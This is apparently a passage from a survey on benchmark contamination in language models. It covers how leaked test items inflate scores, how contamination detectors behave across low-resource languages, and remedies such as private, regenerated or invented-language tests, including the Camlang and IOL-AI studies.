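Some models still reproduce leaked test items after very large training runs, although these results might lead one to expect most leaks to disappear. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported an audit of four public base models, which are models that have only been pretrained. The auditors gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, along with their answers. Over many runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval (a set of Python programming problems), 80% of GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and 7% of MMLU. It also copied the misspelling "examble" from one HumanEval problem. The planted-leak experiments suggest that such items appeared many times or late in training,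 but the auditors could not see the corpus.

They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE's 16.6-point drop could overstate or understate how much the leaked items raised its score. It could be too large because the method treats every leaked question as one the model would otherwise have failed. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score is 3.7%, for example, and a current model could surely write more than 4% of those short programs unaided. The drop could also be too small, because the method misses any leak that the model cannot recite. Measuring the effect would require a second ERNIE trained without the test items.

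### Fine-tuning on test items

A leak during fine-tuning can raise a score far more, because the fine-tuning dataset is small and little training comes after it. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword test questions until a text search no longer matched them to the originals. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the reworded questions and tested them on the original ones.

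| Benchmark | Model | Score before (%) | Score after training on rewordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Training on translated test items also raised scores. The smaller Llama reached 74.3% on MMLU after training on a Chinese version of the questions and answer options, and the smaller CodeLlama reached 45.7% on HumanEval after training on solutions written in C.

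These figures are close to a worst case. For MMLU, the models trained on the reworded test 16 times. The before and after scores are not strictly comparable, at least on MMLU and GSM8K, because the original models had five worked examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned ones had none, but that could hardly explain a gain of 40 points. This heavy exposure to the test probably explains why paraphrases helped so much here and not at all in the pretraining experiment by Wei and colleagues, where all the planted texts together made up less than 0.1% of the corpus.

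A more diluted leak gives a smaller gain. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples mixed with three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples alone and 61.2% when fine-tuned on 1.2 million. The leak therefore raised scores without much clean training data, but on average by less than a large amount of clean data did.

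In all these experiments the model could have answered some questions without the leak. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, removed that possibility by writing 2,048 new programming tasks whose answers nobody could work out. Each task has a blank with four possible values, and a private list determines which one is right, so a model that was not trained on the list should score 25% by guessing. Singh split the tasks into two halves and trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, on the answers to each half. Each task's answer was therefore in the training data of only one adapter, so comparing the two adapters cancelled out differences in difficulty.

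Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points across two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and tasks in two programming languages. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when he renamed the tables and data fields. In the MATH experiment, by contrast, rewording eliminated the gain. A link between a code and a value is much shorter than a worked solution, and the code stayed the same in every version of the task.

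The result is good evidence that leaked answers raise scores, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up. Each adapter saw the answers to its tasks 64 times during fine-tuning, and Singh then applied the adapters at a reduced scale of 0.28 to 0.44. Each combination of model and programming language had only one adapter for each half of the tasks. The gain of 3 to 11 points therefore cannot be used to correct a contaminated MMLU score.

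### Training data that only resembles the test

Removing every copy and rewording of a test item would still leave training examples that teach the same solution with a different problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call these semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of the open model Olmo 3 contains a differently written program that does the same thing.

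A search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and another language model judged the closest matches. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of competition programming problems from CodeForces. None of the filters taken from published model reports removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on artificial duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries, raised its accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy rose just as much on the other half of the questions, for which the model had seen no duplicates, so it had evidently learned something about this type of puzzle. Its score on a second set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the learning was narrow. But Olmo 3 scored 28% there, when guessing would give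 about 24%, so the second test may have been too hard to show any improvement.

In a more realistic version of the experiment, 125 MuSR questions each had four duplicates among 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP problems in Olmo 3's data. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on questions without duplicates was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning in all three models. For Olmo 3 the gap appeared only late, partly because the clean model had got worse by then. The rate is realistic only for a single question, since the duplicates of all 125 questions together made up one training example in twenty.

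Duplicates of logic-grid puzzles from another benchmark, ZebraLogic, barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. But Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's items, word for word, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, so that test was compromised from the start. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error. Duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy by 7 points on MBPP questions that had no duplicates, but they also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a second programming test, from 55% to 67%. The model may simply have learned more Python, which is a legitimate result of training.

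As with other distributional contamination, the extra points on MuSR count as inflation only if the developer claims that the model reasons well in general. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a model trained on every common type of task could be useful even if it generalises poorly, but want developers to disclose when they have built such a model.

### Overlap that leaves the score unchanged

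Test items in the training data do not always raise a score. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* measured how much 13 benchmarks overlapped with the training data of seven models from two older families, Llama 1 and Pythia. It estimated the gain from a leak by subtracting a model's score on the questions without significant overlap from its score on the whole benchmark. On COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, up to about half the questions overlapped with the training data, yet no model gained measurably. The Pythia models also gained nothing on GSM8K, MBPP or MATH despite plenty of overlap, while Llama 1 models gained on all three.

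The study's main conclusion, however, is that leaked test items can raise scores substantially. For the largest Llama 1 model, it estimated gains of 18 points on HumanEval, 25 on Big Bench Hard (a collection of hard reasoning tasks), and at least 10 on MMLU. It argues that developers had reported negligible effects because their searches flagged harmless matches and missed harmful ones. The study's own estimates are correlational, and the questions without overlap may have been harder. It also used whichever search method and threshold gave the clearest gap for each model and benchmark, which probably pushes the estimates up. Because it counted overlap without a gain as a false match, it could not show that a real leak had no effect.

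The planted-leak experiments help explain why some leaks did not raise scores. The matching text may lack the answer, as when Kocyigit and colleagues leaked only one side of each translation. The model may be too weak to use what it has seen, which could be true of Pythia on mathematics and was apparently true of the 8-billion-parameter model on Wolof. A strong model may have little left to gain. The larger Llama 1 models benefited less than the smaller ones from overlap with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, probably because they could already answer most of the questions. Long training on new text after a leak can also erase its effect, but this does not protect against test items that enter during fine-tuning, after most of the training is over.

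## Leakage in benchmarks for low-resource languages

A benchmark in a low-resource language can still be contaminated, because models have read some text in many such languages and the questions usually exist in English too. When Kocyigit and colleagues leaked translations in three languages their models had never seen, scores hardly moved, but that may not hold for languages the models have seen.

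### How leaks reach a small language's tests

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. It counts each dataset in each language as one row. Of these rows, 56% are translated from English, 36% originated in the language itself, and 8% are partial adaptations. For the languages with the least digital text, only about one row in five originated in the language itself.

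If an English benchmark leaks into training data, its translations may be contaminated too. MGSM, for example, consists of school mathematics problems translated from GSM8K, and Baidu's ERNIE base model could recite 80% of GSM8K. A model that has memorised the answer to an English problem may need only enough Swahili to recognise the problem in order to answer the Swahili version.

Benchmarks can also leak through parallel text. FLORES, the most widely used translation test for small languages, has about 2,000 public sentences from English web pages, with translations into some 200 languages. A copy in any one language reveals the content of all the others, and the English pages were online before the test existed. Kocyigit and colleagues dropped 900 of 3,036 FLORES items in Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba because they overlapped with the training corpus. They had deliberately kept those languages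 out of the corpus, so the matches were presumably in the English text. Since each English sentence is paired with a translation in each of the three languages, 300 matching sentences would account for all 900 items.

Sometimes benchmark text in a low-resource language leaks into training data. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports a search of training text in 208 languages for the first ten tokens of each FLORES sentence. The people who compiled the text said they had excluded FLORES, and 72% of the languages had no matches. Samoan had 7,155, more than three for every sentence in the test, and the paper leaves it out of the analysis.

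A language may also have only one corpus, so the training and test sentences must both come from it. Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026), in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, tried to reproduce a reported score of 61.5 BLEU for translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German, but the released model scored only 37.0. The test set had only 50 usable sentences, and the German translations of 16 of them also appeared in the training data. Most of these were medical formulas such as "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked"), which occurs 87 times in the training data. Across five models, scores on those 16 sentences were 29 to 47 BLEU points higher than on the other 34, where the best model scored 39.2.

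Part of that gap is legitimate, since anyone learning to read Egyptian medical texts also learns the stock phrases. Splitting the data by document would not have solved the problem, because half of the 16 translations also occur in other documents. When Toutou and colleagues removed every training sentence that came from a test document, the score on the 16 fell by only 4.6 points. But they continued from a model that had already trained on the removed sentences, which may partly explain why the drop was small.

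Translating a benchmark with a language model can also favor models fine-tuned on text from a similar translator, even if no test item leaks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) translated GSM8K into Greek with a commercial model from the same family that wrote its training examples, and kept 250 human-translated problems as a check. Before fine-tuning, the base model scored 95.6% on the human translations and 90.7% on the machine ones, while all three fine-tuned versions did slightly better on the machine ones. With the machine translations included, one fine-tuned model appeared to beat the base by 0.6 points, but on the human translations it trailed by 1.1. The problems were new to the fine-tuned model but the style of Greek was familiar, so a search for copied items would not detect the advantage.

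These problems matter more when a language has no second test for comparison. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the 160 languages in their three lowest resource classes typically have tests in one to three of 15 task categories, all from a single benchmark. The ten best-resourced languages have tests in a median of 14 categories. The paper reports that 48 of 219 languages, or 22%, appear in only one dataset, but it gives the share as 37% in one place and 36% in others. A 36% share would be about 79 languages. Whichever figure is wrong, at least a fifth of the languages depend on a single dataset.

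### What the October 2026 audit found

Uppadhyay and colleagues ran two detection methods on seven open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The first, an adapted version of STAMP, compares the published wording with paraphrases. They applied it to each model in each language and flagged a combination when p was below 0.05. The second, DCQ, is a recognition quiz on which guessing would give a score of 20%.

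| Dataset | Content | Pairs flagged by STAMP (%) | DCQ recognition rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | Spotting paraphrases | 67.9 | 32.6 |
| MGSM | School mathematics | 45.5 | 30.9 |
| AfriMGSM | School mathematics in African languages | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| IndicParam | Knowledge, low-resource Indian languages | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| MMMLU | Translated MMLU | 2.0 | 19.6 |
| Global MMLU | Translated MMLU | 1.7 | 17.5 |
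| FLORES | Translation | 1.2 | not run |
| INCLUDE | Knowledge | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| MILU | Knowledge, Indian languages | 0.0 | 21.7 |

The results for PAWS-X and MGSM are strong evidence of leaks, since both methods found them. Uppadhyay and colleagues infer from the other results that a dataset's age and prominence predict contamination. FLORES, released in 2021 and among the most cited multilingual tests, does not fit that pattern. The newest datasets also had little opportunity to leak. MILU and INCLUDE appeared in November 2024 and Global MMLU in December. Four of the seven models were released by the end of that month, so they could hardly have been trained on the published files.

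The rates are also suspiciously low. At a threshold of 0.05, a well-calibrated test flags about 5% of clean pairs by chance. On FLORES that would be about 63 of the 1,252 pairs, but STAMP flagged 15. The adapted test therefore seems biased against flagging pairs, likely because language models prefer model-written text, a problem Rastogi and colleagues had warned about.

The results for Global MMLU are similar. STAMP flagged none of its 42 language versions, including English, for six of the seven models, even though copies of the English MMLU questions are widespread on the web. The IndicParam rate is probably noise. All three flags were on models released before the benchmark, so they are false alarms unless the questions were already online.

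The audit reviewed 23 model releases and found that 87% had no contamination analysis and eight had no multilingual benchmark. The three that reported some testing were the open models Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS, but none of their tests covered leakage from one language to another. Gemma's inclusion is also questionable, because its entry describes a method of weighting training text by quality.

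### Why detectors work less well in small languages

Both methods use a language model to build the leakage test, and that model works better in some languages than in others. GPT-4.1 wrote the near-copies for DCQ. They differed from the originals by an average of 48.1% in the English version of Global MMLU, but by only 5.8% in the Amharic version of AfriMGSM. Near-copies that close keep the score near chance whether or not the item leaked. Uppadhyay and colleagues expect a similar problem with the STAMP paraphrases in languages very different from English.

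A low contamination rate in a small language may reflect a weak detector. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) introduced a method, DCQ, for finding verbatim leaks by testing whether a model can pick a question's original wording from a set of near-copies. On AfriMGSM, DCQ recognition averaged 45.7% for the English questions and 15.3% for the African-language versions. The gap could come from poor near-copies in the African languages, or from models having seen only the English wording. In the second case the African-language test has still leaked, because the models may know the answers.

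The benchmark's name also affects the quiz results. When Uppadhyay and colleagues gave models the same 100 English problems under the names AfriMGSM and MGSM, the recognition rate changed by 9.7 points on average and by 23 for Gemma-3-12B. The highest and lowest dataset averages in the table are only 18 points apart, so a ten-point difference between two languages or two models is weak evidence that one has more leakage than the other.

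They recommend validating a detector separately in each language and trusting a result only when different methods agree. One way to validate it would be to plant a known leak in that language and see whether the detector finds it. This would take far more work than running the detector, and for most of the 219 languages nobody has done it.

### Conflicting results on FLORES

The low rate for FLORES contradicts earlier work. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) checked seven models on seven benchmarks and flagged 45 of the 49 combinations, including FLORES in all seven models. Uppadhyay and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods tested for surface overlap, while STAMP tests for signs of memorisation, but this is not quite right, because Ahuja and colleagues used the order test, which, like STAMP, uses the model's probabilities.

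A better explanation is that the order test gave one result per model for the whole benchmark. Ahuja and colleagues pooled 5,000 items from all the languages in each dataset, so a leak in a few languages could be enough to flag the model. False alarms are also possible because FLORES takes several consecutive sentences from each source article, which makes its published order easier to predict even for a model that has never seen the file. If the shuffles also mixed languages, the published order would have been easier still to predict, because it keeps each language together.

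Contamination tests have given conflicting results for Llama 3.1 8B. The order test flagged it on FLORES, while STAMP flagged it in 3 of 204 languages. Ahuja and colleagues also flagged its instruction-tuned version, which other researchers have since used as an example of a clean model.

A third kind of evidence comes from testing whether models do worse on sentences that resemble those in FLORES but cannot have leaked. *Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to rewrite 200 FLORES sentences for 27 combinations of language and place. The model replaced people, organisations and places with local ones but kept the sentence structure, and speakers who had lived in each place corrected the results. The English reference translations were changed to match. Thirty-two open models then translated both the original and the rewritten sentences into English.

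On the rewritten sentences, most models scored within 2 BLEU points of their original result, and the average change was −0.49. Two models lost more than 8 points, possibly because they had overfitted to FLORES. Any leak apparently did little for the scores of most other models. But the experiment covered only translation into English, and Kocyigit and colleagues had found larger effects in the other direction. The rewritten sentences also keep the structure of the originals, so a model that had learned that structure from a leak would keep some of its advantage.

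### Leaks across translation directions

Bloomz's developers list FLORES among its fine-tuning data, so the leak is certain. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, had the 7-billion-parameter version translate 997 FLORES sentences between every pair of 15 languages. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no reported training on FLORES. Bloomz reached 40 to 90 BLEU whenever the target was English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Chinese, Tamil, Malayalam or Odia. Llama reached 30 to 40 BLEU in only a few directions between well-resourced languages.

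Bloomz was also tested on two other collections of Indian-language translations, to check whether it was simply good at Tamil. It could barely translate them.

| Test set | English to Malayalam (BLEU) | English to Odia (BLEU) | English to Tamil (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 75.4 | 69.2 | 87.6 |
| PMIndia | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Mann-ki-Baat | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The leak also raised Bloomz's scores for translation from Ewe and Maori, which it had never trained on. It scored above 10 BLEU when translating from them into some of the other languages, higher than Llama. The memorised text is on the target side, so once the model has learned the Tamil sentences, a source sentence in almost any language can prompt it to produce them. Its scores for translation into Ewe, Maori, Bambara, Fon and Kikuyu were all close to zero.

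Contamination can also raise scores when the source sentence is reworded. Tan and colleagues had Llama translate the FLORES sentences from Portuguese into Vietnamese, then gave Bloomz these versions instead of the original Vietnamese. Bloomz still scored 79 BLEU when translating them into Tamil, although they overlapped with the originals at only 31 BLEU. A few of the new versions shared almost no wording with the originals but still led to scores of 20 to 60.

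Tan and colleagues noticed that the garbled sources often kept their names and numbers, and suspected that these were prompting the recall. Replacing all the names and numbers lowered Bloomz's scores by 10 to 20 BLEU points. They propose this replacement as a way to detect memorisation, but Llama also lost about 10 points. Tan and colleagues scored the output against the original references, so even a correct translation of a changed name lost points. *Cultivar* avoids this problem by changing the reference as well.

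To test whether leaks spread across translation directions, one study fine-tuned Llama heavily on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages, then tested it on pairs without English, such as French to German. BLEU rose by up to 16 points on most of these pairs. But COMET, a learned measure of whether a translation preserves the meaning, fell in every direction except into Maori and Xhosa. Llama had memorised some of the sentences and become worse at translating the rest, yet a leaderboard ranked by BLEU would have shown an improvement.

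### Leaks hidden by translation

Multiple-choice tests can also leak across languages, as Abbas and colleagues showed with Arabic translations of MMLU items. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and three models of between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on English data, to which they added translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items. The table gives accuracy on the English originals.

| Model | No Arabic test items (%) | All Arabic test items (%) |
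|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 58.1 |

Accuracy rose at every step for all four models, although Gemma's rose only from just below to just above the 25% expected from guessing. Detection in English largely failed. Min-K%++ had an AUC between 0.33 and 0.44 on MMLU, which is worse than chance. A version of the hidden-option test that also shuffled the options, to see whether the model remembered their old positions, gave a strong signal only for Llama.

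Abbas and colleagues then compared each model's answers to the same question in English, Arabic and French. Agreement across all three languages rose from 27% to 85% for Gemma, but only from 24% to 31% for Mistral, which had gained the most accuracy. A model that has learned the subject will also give the same answer in every language, so they treat agreement as a warning sign, not proof of a leak.

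The design has an acknowledged weakness. The Arabic items were added to a fixed amount of English data, so models with more leaked items also had more training, which may explain part of the gain. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, and Mistral's score fell by more than half at full exposure. Leaked questions are less useful on this test because the model can find the answer in the passage.

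The experiment also tested leakage from Arabic to English, while the main concern for a small language is leakage from English. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* as evidence of this, but its main experiment trained models on translated tests and scored them in English. Tan and colleagues' work is more relevant, since a Tamil answer learned from one language was available from many others. There is still little direct evidence that an English leak raises scores on, say, a Yoruba multiple-choice test.

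### When the model cannot read the language

These results seem to conflict with Kocyigit and colleagues' finding that even 100 leaked copies of the test did not help with translation from Achinese, Wolof or Yoruba into English. Kocyigit and colleagues' models had memorised the test less strongly, because the copies were scattered through 325 billion tokens of general text, while Bloomz and the fine-tuned Llama saw the test in concentrated form during fine-tuning. Kocyigit and colleagues' models also could not read the three languages, so they had little to connect a Wolof sentence with the English one they had seen. Bloomz could not read Ewe either, but it had memorised the test strongly enough that a familiar name or number may have been enough to trigger recall.

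Leaked test data therefore seems to help only if the model can both recognise the question and write the answer. The near-zero scores for translation into Ewe and Maori fit this, as does the Arabic result, where the models had at least some grasp of both languages. Writing the answer is easy in a multiple-choice test, since it is only a letter.

Models know most low-resource languages a little, and Kocyigit and colleagues' results suggest that a leak raises scores most at this level of knowledge. A leaked test in a small language can also appear clean for years because no model knows the language well enough to benefit from the leak. When a later model learns enough to recognise the questions, its score may jump, and an evaluator with only that test could not tell how much of the jump came from learning the language and how much from the leaked answers.

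## Choosing a remedy and the case for an unseen language

Detecting a leak is unreliable and correcting a score for one is even harder, so an evaluator who distrusts a benchmark is often better off changing the test. The evaluator can keep the items private, write new ones after the model's training cutoff, alter or regenerate old ones, or write the test in a language that is absent from the model's training data. None of these remedies prevents all five types of contamination. The first four rows of the table below follow the reasoning of Angulo and colleagues, and the last row extends their definitions to unseen languages.

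| Remedy | Direct | Derivative | Temporal | Distributional | Acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Closed while private | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Items on matters unsettled at the training cutoff | Closed for that model | Closed only if the sources are new too | Closed | Open | Open |
| Altered old items | Weakened | Open | Open | Measurable | Open |
| Items regenerated by a published procedure | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
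| Unseen language | Closed while the language is secret and the content new | Depends on the content | Depends on the content | Weakened | Weakened |

### Private items and new items

A less strict version of a private test set publishes the questions and withholds only the answers. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders then depend on a central scorer, which makes it hard to verify a result or study the errors.

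Newly written items protect a score only for models whose training data end before the items appear. *CoEval* (2026), which presents a system for generating test items, reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, was trained until it had memorised 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on those questions, while GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. The fresh questions were somewhat harder, since the small model had scored about 10 points lower on them before it memorised anything. Allowing for that, memorisation added about 16 points to its score on the public questions.

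Newly written questions can still be contaminated, because they may draw on old documents or follow familiar templates.

### Altering old items

Good new questions are expensive. GPQA, a graduate-level science test with 448 questions, cost more than $120,000, according to *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Many evaluators rework old benchmarks instead, and Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of doing so, from swapping in synonyms to having a language model write new questions.

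One study deliberately contaminated ten models, of 3 to 34 billion parameters, that had passed three detection tests on all five of its benchmarks. In the mild version, each model trained once on a benchmark mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples. In the intensive version, it trained three times on the benchmark alone. Detection tests miss many leaks, so some of the models may already have been contaminated. This is least likely for RepliQA, a recent set of questions about fictional people and places.

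Sun and colleagues scored each method on two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the questions are altered. Resistance is the share of altered questions on which the model gets the same result before and after it is contaminated with the originals. Both compare results question by question, because an average can hide changes. Suppose a clean model answers only questions 1 and 2 of five correctly, and only questions 4 and 5 after they are all reworded. Its accuracy is 40% both times, but four of the five results have changed, so fidelity is 0.2.

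The table gives results for mild contamination.

| Method | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| Six edits combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.957 | 0.871 |
| New questions on the same facts | 0.655 | 0.971 | not tested | not tested |

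None of the 16 methods that keep a question's meaning was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unaltered test on every benchmark. The four methods that generate new questions were significantly more resistant on both benchmarks where they applied, but they had low fidelity. Heavy editing can also make the original answer wrong, as when one method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about elections in the United States.

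The translation results are the most relevant to the case for an unseen language. Translating MMLU into Chinese gave no protection by this measure, while translating RepliQA removed nearly all the effect of the leak. This is probably because an MMLU answer is only a letter, while a RepliQA answer is free text about a made-up person. If so, translation alone won't protect a multiple-choice test when the model can read the new language.

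Fidelity also shows that a score in an unseen language cannot serve as a cleaned-up score on the English original. Liu and colleagues adapted 47 questions from CommonsenseQA, a public English benchmark, into Camlang, a language they invented. GPT-5 answered 45 correctly in English and at most 22 in Camlang, so at least 23 results changed and fidelity was no higher than 0.51. Fidelity this low is acceptable if the aim is to test how a model uses a new language.

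According to Angulo and colleagues, publishing a procedure that generates fresh items on demand prevents three of the five types of contamination. They do not include derivative contamination among the three, and a model with web access can still search for answers. A developer can also use the procedure to generate training data, and training of this kind raised scores on new puzzles in the MuSR experiments.

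### The argument for an unseen language

Liu and colleagues argue that because no Camlang text was in the training data, models cannot have copied the test items or learned the language beforehand. Since models answer the same questions almost perfectly in English, they conclude that failures in Camlang must come from failing to use the grammar book and dictionary.

#### Could the items have leaked?

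Liu and colleagues claim "zero data contamination" for Camlang. To prevent contamination, they published only an overview with a few sample words and withheld the grammar book and dictionary. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the experiment, but publishing the books would let the next round of web crawls collect them.

Even if a language is unpublished, testing a hosted model on it means sharing it with the model's provider. To test GPT-5, Liu and colleagues had to send OpenAI both books, either as uploaded files or inside the prompt. Whether such material ends up in training data depends on the provider's policies, which an evaluator cannot inspect. An evaluator can avoid the problem by running open models on private machines, but that excludes most of the strongest models.

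Keeping the language secret also does not keep the questions secret. The Camlang questions came from a public benchmark, and Angulo and colleagues count a translated item as leaked if the original was in the training text. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by editing some questions and choosing the answers themselves, because the public test set has no answer key. Still, a model that works out the Camlang words for "cat", "continent" and "ship" may be able to guess how a cat could get to another continent without using the grammar. New content in a secret language would prevent this.

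#### Could prior knowledge help?

A model with no knowledge of Camlang can still know a lot that applies to it. Of the 1,511 dictionary entries, 122 are loanwords, and 42 of those are meant to be recognisable, such as *rajdiw* for "radio", so Liu and colleagues withheld the etymologies from the models. Every grammatical feature of Camlang also occurs in some natural language. Camlang matches Turkish on 63% of the features that could be compared and English on 44%, so a model trained on a lot of Turkish text may start with an advantage.

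Worked examples can help a model more when a new programming language resembles one it already knows. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites an experiment in which examples raised a model's accuracy in Pyth, a terse relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. In the five obscure languages that *EsoLang-Bench* tests, which work quite differently from Python, examples added only 0.8 points on average. Those five languages are rare but publicly documented, so models may still have seen them in training.

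Knowing the language itself probably helps more. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that the 19 puzzles OpenAI's o1 model solved perfectly were mainly about well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. Most of these were also among the easier puzzles, so familiarity with the language may not fully explain the result.

Prior knowledge of this kind does not invalidate the test. People also use the languages they know to learn a new one, and the person who took the Camlang test was a linguistics student. This step in the argument holds if it is limited to the claim that the model has no knowledge of this particular language.

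#### Must a failure come from the language?

Models scored between 85% and 98% on the English questions and between 21% and 47% on the Camlang ones, where guessing would give about 17%. The student answered 43 of the 47 questions correctly in English and 41 in Camlang, which shows that someone can learn enough Camlang from the two books to answer most of the questions. But this result comes from one person, who took about 11 minutes per Camlang question.

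The English control differs from the Camlang test in more than the language. Models answering in English got only a short question, while models answering in Camlang also got a grammar book and a dictionary and had to find the relevant parts. OpenAI's o3 answered 13 of the 47 Camlang questions correctly when it had to search the books as uploaded files, and 22 when their full text was in the prompt. The language and the questions were the same, so this difference of 19 percentage points comes from how the model received the books. GPT-5's scores under the two set-ups differed by only two questions.

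Unfamiliar spelling can cause trouble in the same way, since a model may split strange letter sequences into many small tokens. The step therefore fails unless the evaluator adds controls that keep the length, the format and the unfamiliar spelling but remove the new language. For example, the evaluator can ask the English questions with the same books attached, or respell English by a simple rule and supply the key.

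Success is easier to interpret than failure. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) designed the tasks in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* around this point. They described fictional languages in English, chose rules that go against common patterns in ordinary text, and gave no examples of correct output. They ran each of five model set-ups 50 times per rule, and for every rule at least one model clearly followed the instructions. Copying could hardly explain this. The result shows that some models can apply a described rule, but it does not measure how reliably they do so.

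### Fresh puzzles written by people

An evaluator can get many of the same benefits without inventing a language. The International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL) is an annual contest in which secondary-school students work out the rules of a language they probably do not know from a small amount of data. A committee writes new problems every year, designed to need no outside knowledge. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave the 2026 problems to language models before the students saw them.

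The five problems covered Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo. Members of the IOL jury uploaded them to a private dataset that neither the participants nor the other organisers could see. Teams submitted models for a month, until the students' contest began on July 26. The models ran without internet access on one modest graphics processor for at most 30 minutes. The organisers received 731 submissions from 46 teams. They also tested 15 existing models without those limits, but left out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because using it would have required data retention.

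The organisers first scored the answers by computer. The score is the geometric mean of two percentages, exact matches and chrF, which gives partial credit for overlapping characters. The winning entry had 12.4% exact matches and a chrF of 31.6, so it scored √(12.4 × 31.6), or 19.8. The organisers' best baseline, which used the same 14-billion-parameter model, scored 9.4.

The jury then graded five systems with the marking schemes it had used for the students, which gave points for explaining the rules as well as for the answers. At least two jurors marked each problem without knowing which model had written the solution, and they settled disagreements by discussion. One of the five systems combined four mid-size open models, using the answer key to pick the best model for each task, so its score is an upper limit.

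| System | Jury score | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Four open models combined | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| Winning competition entry | 5.9 | 19.8 |
| Eleventh-placed entry | 2.5 | 14.6 |

The gold-medal threshold was 70, and Claude Opus 4.8's score would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached the silver level. The other three systems did worse than half of the students. Automatic scoring ranked the five systems in the same order as the jury did, but its scores for the weak ones were 12 to 14 points too high. It gave them partial credit for wrong answers that shared letters with the right ones, and it did not count their poor explanations.

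Answer format affected scores here too. The organisers wrote a program to tidy up the outputs, and it raised Claude Opus 4.8's automatic score by 14 points, from 61.0, without changing what the model had worked out. The jury also noticed that models sometimes gave contradictory explanations within one problem, while students tended to build a single analysis. This is probably partly because the organisers had prompted the models separately for each task.

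The problems were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised them. However, the languages were not entirely unseen. All five have short English Wikipedia articles, and public web crawls contain small amounts of text labelled as Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye. In quizzes with four answer choices, nine models answered 73% to 94% of questions about the languages correctly and identified real words 38% to 75% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

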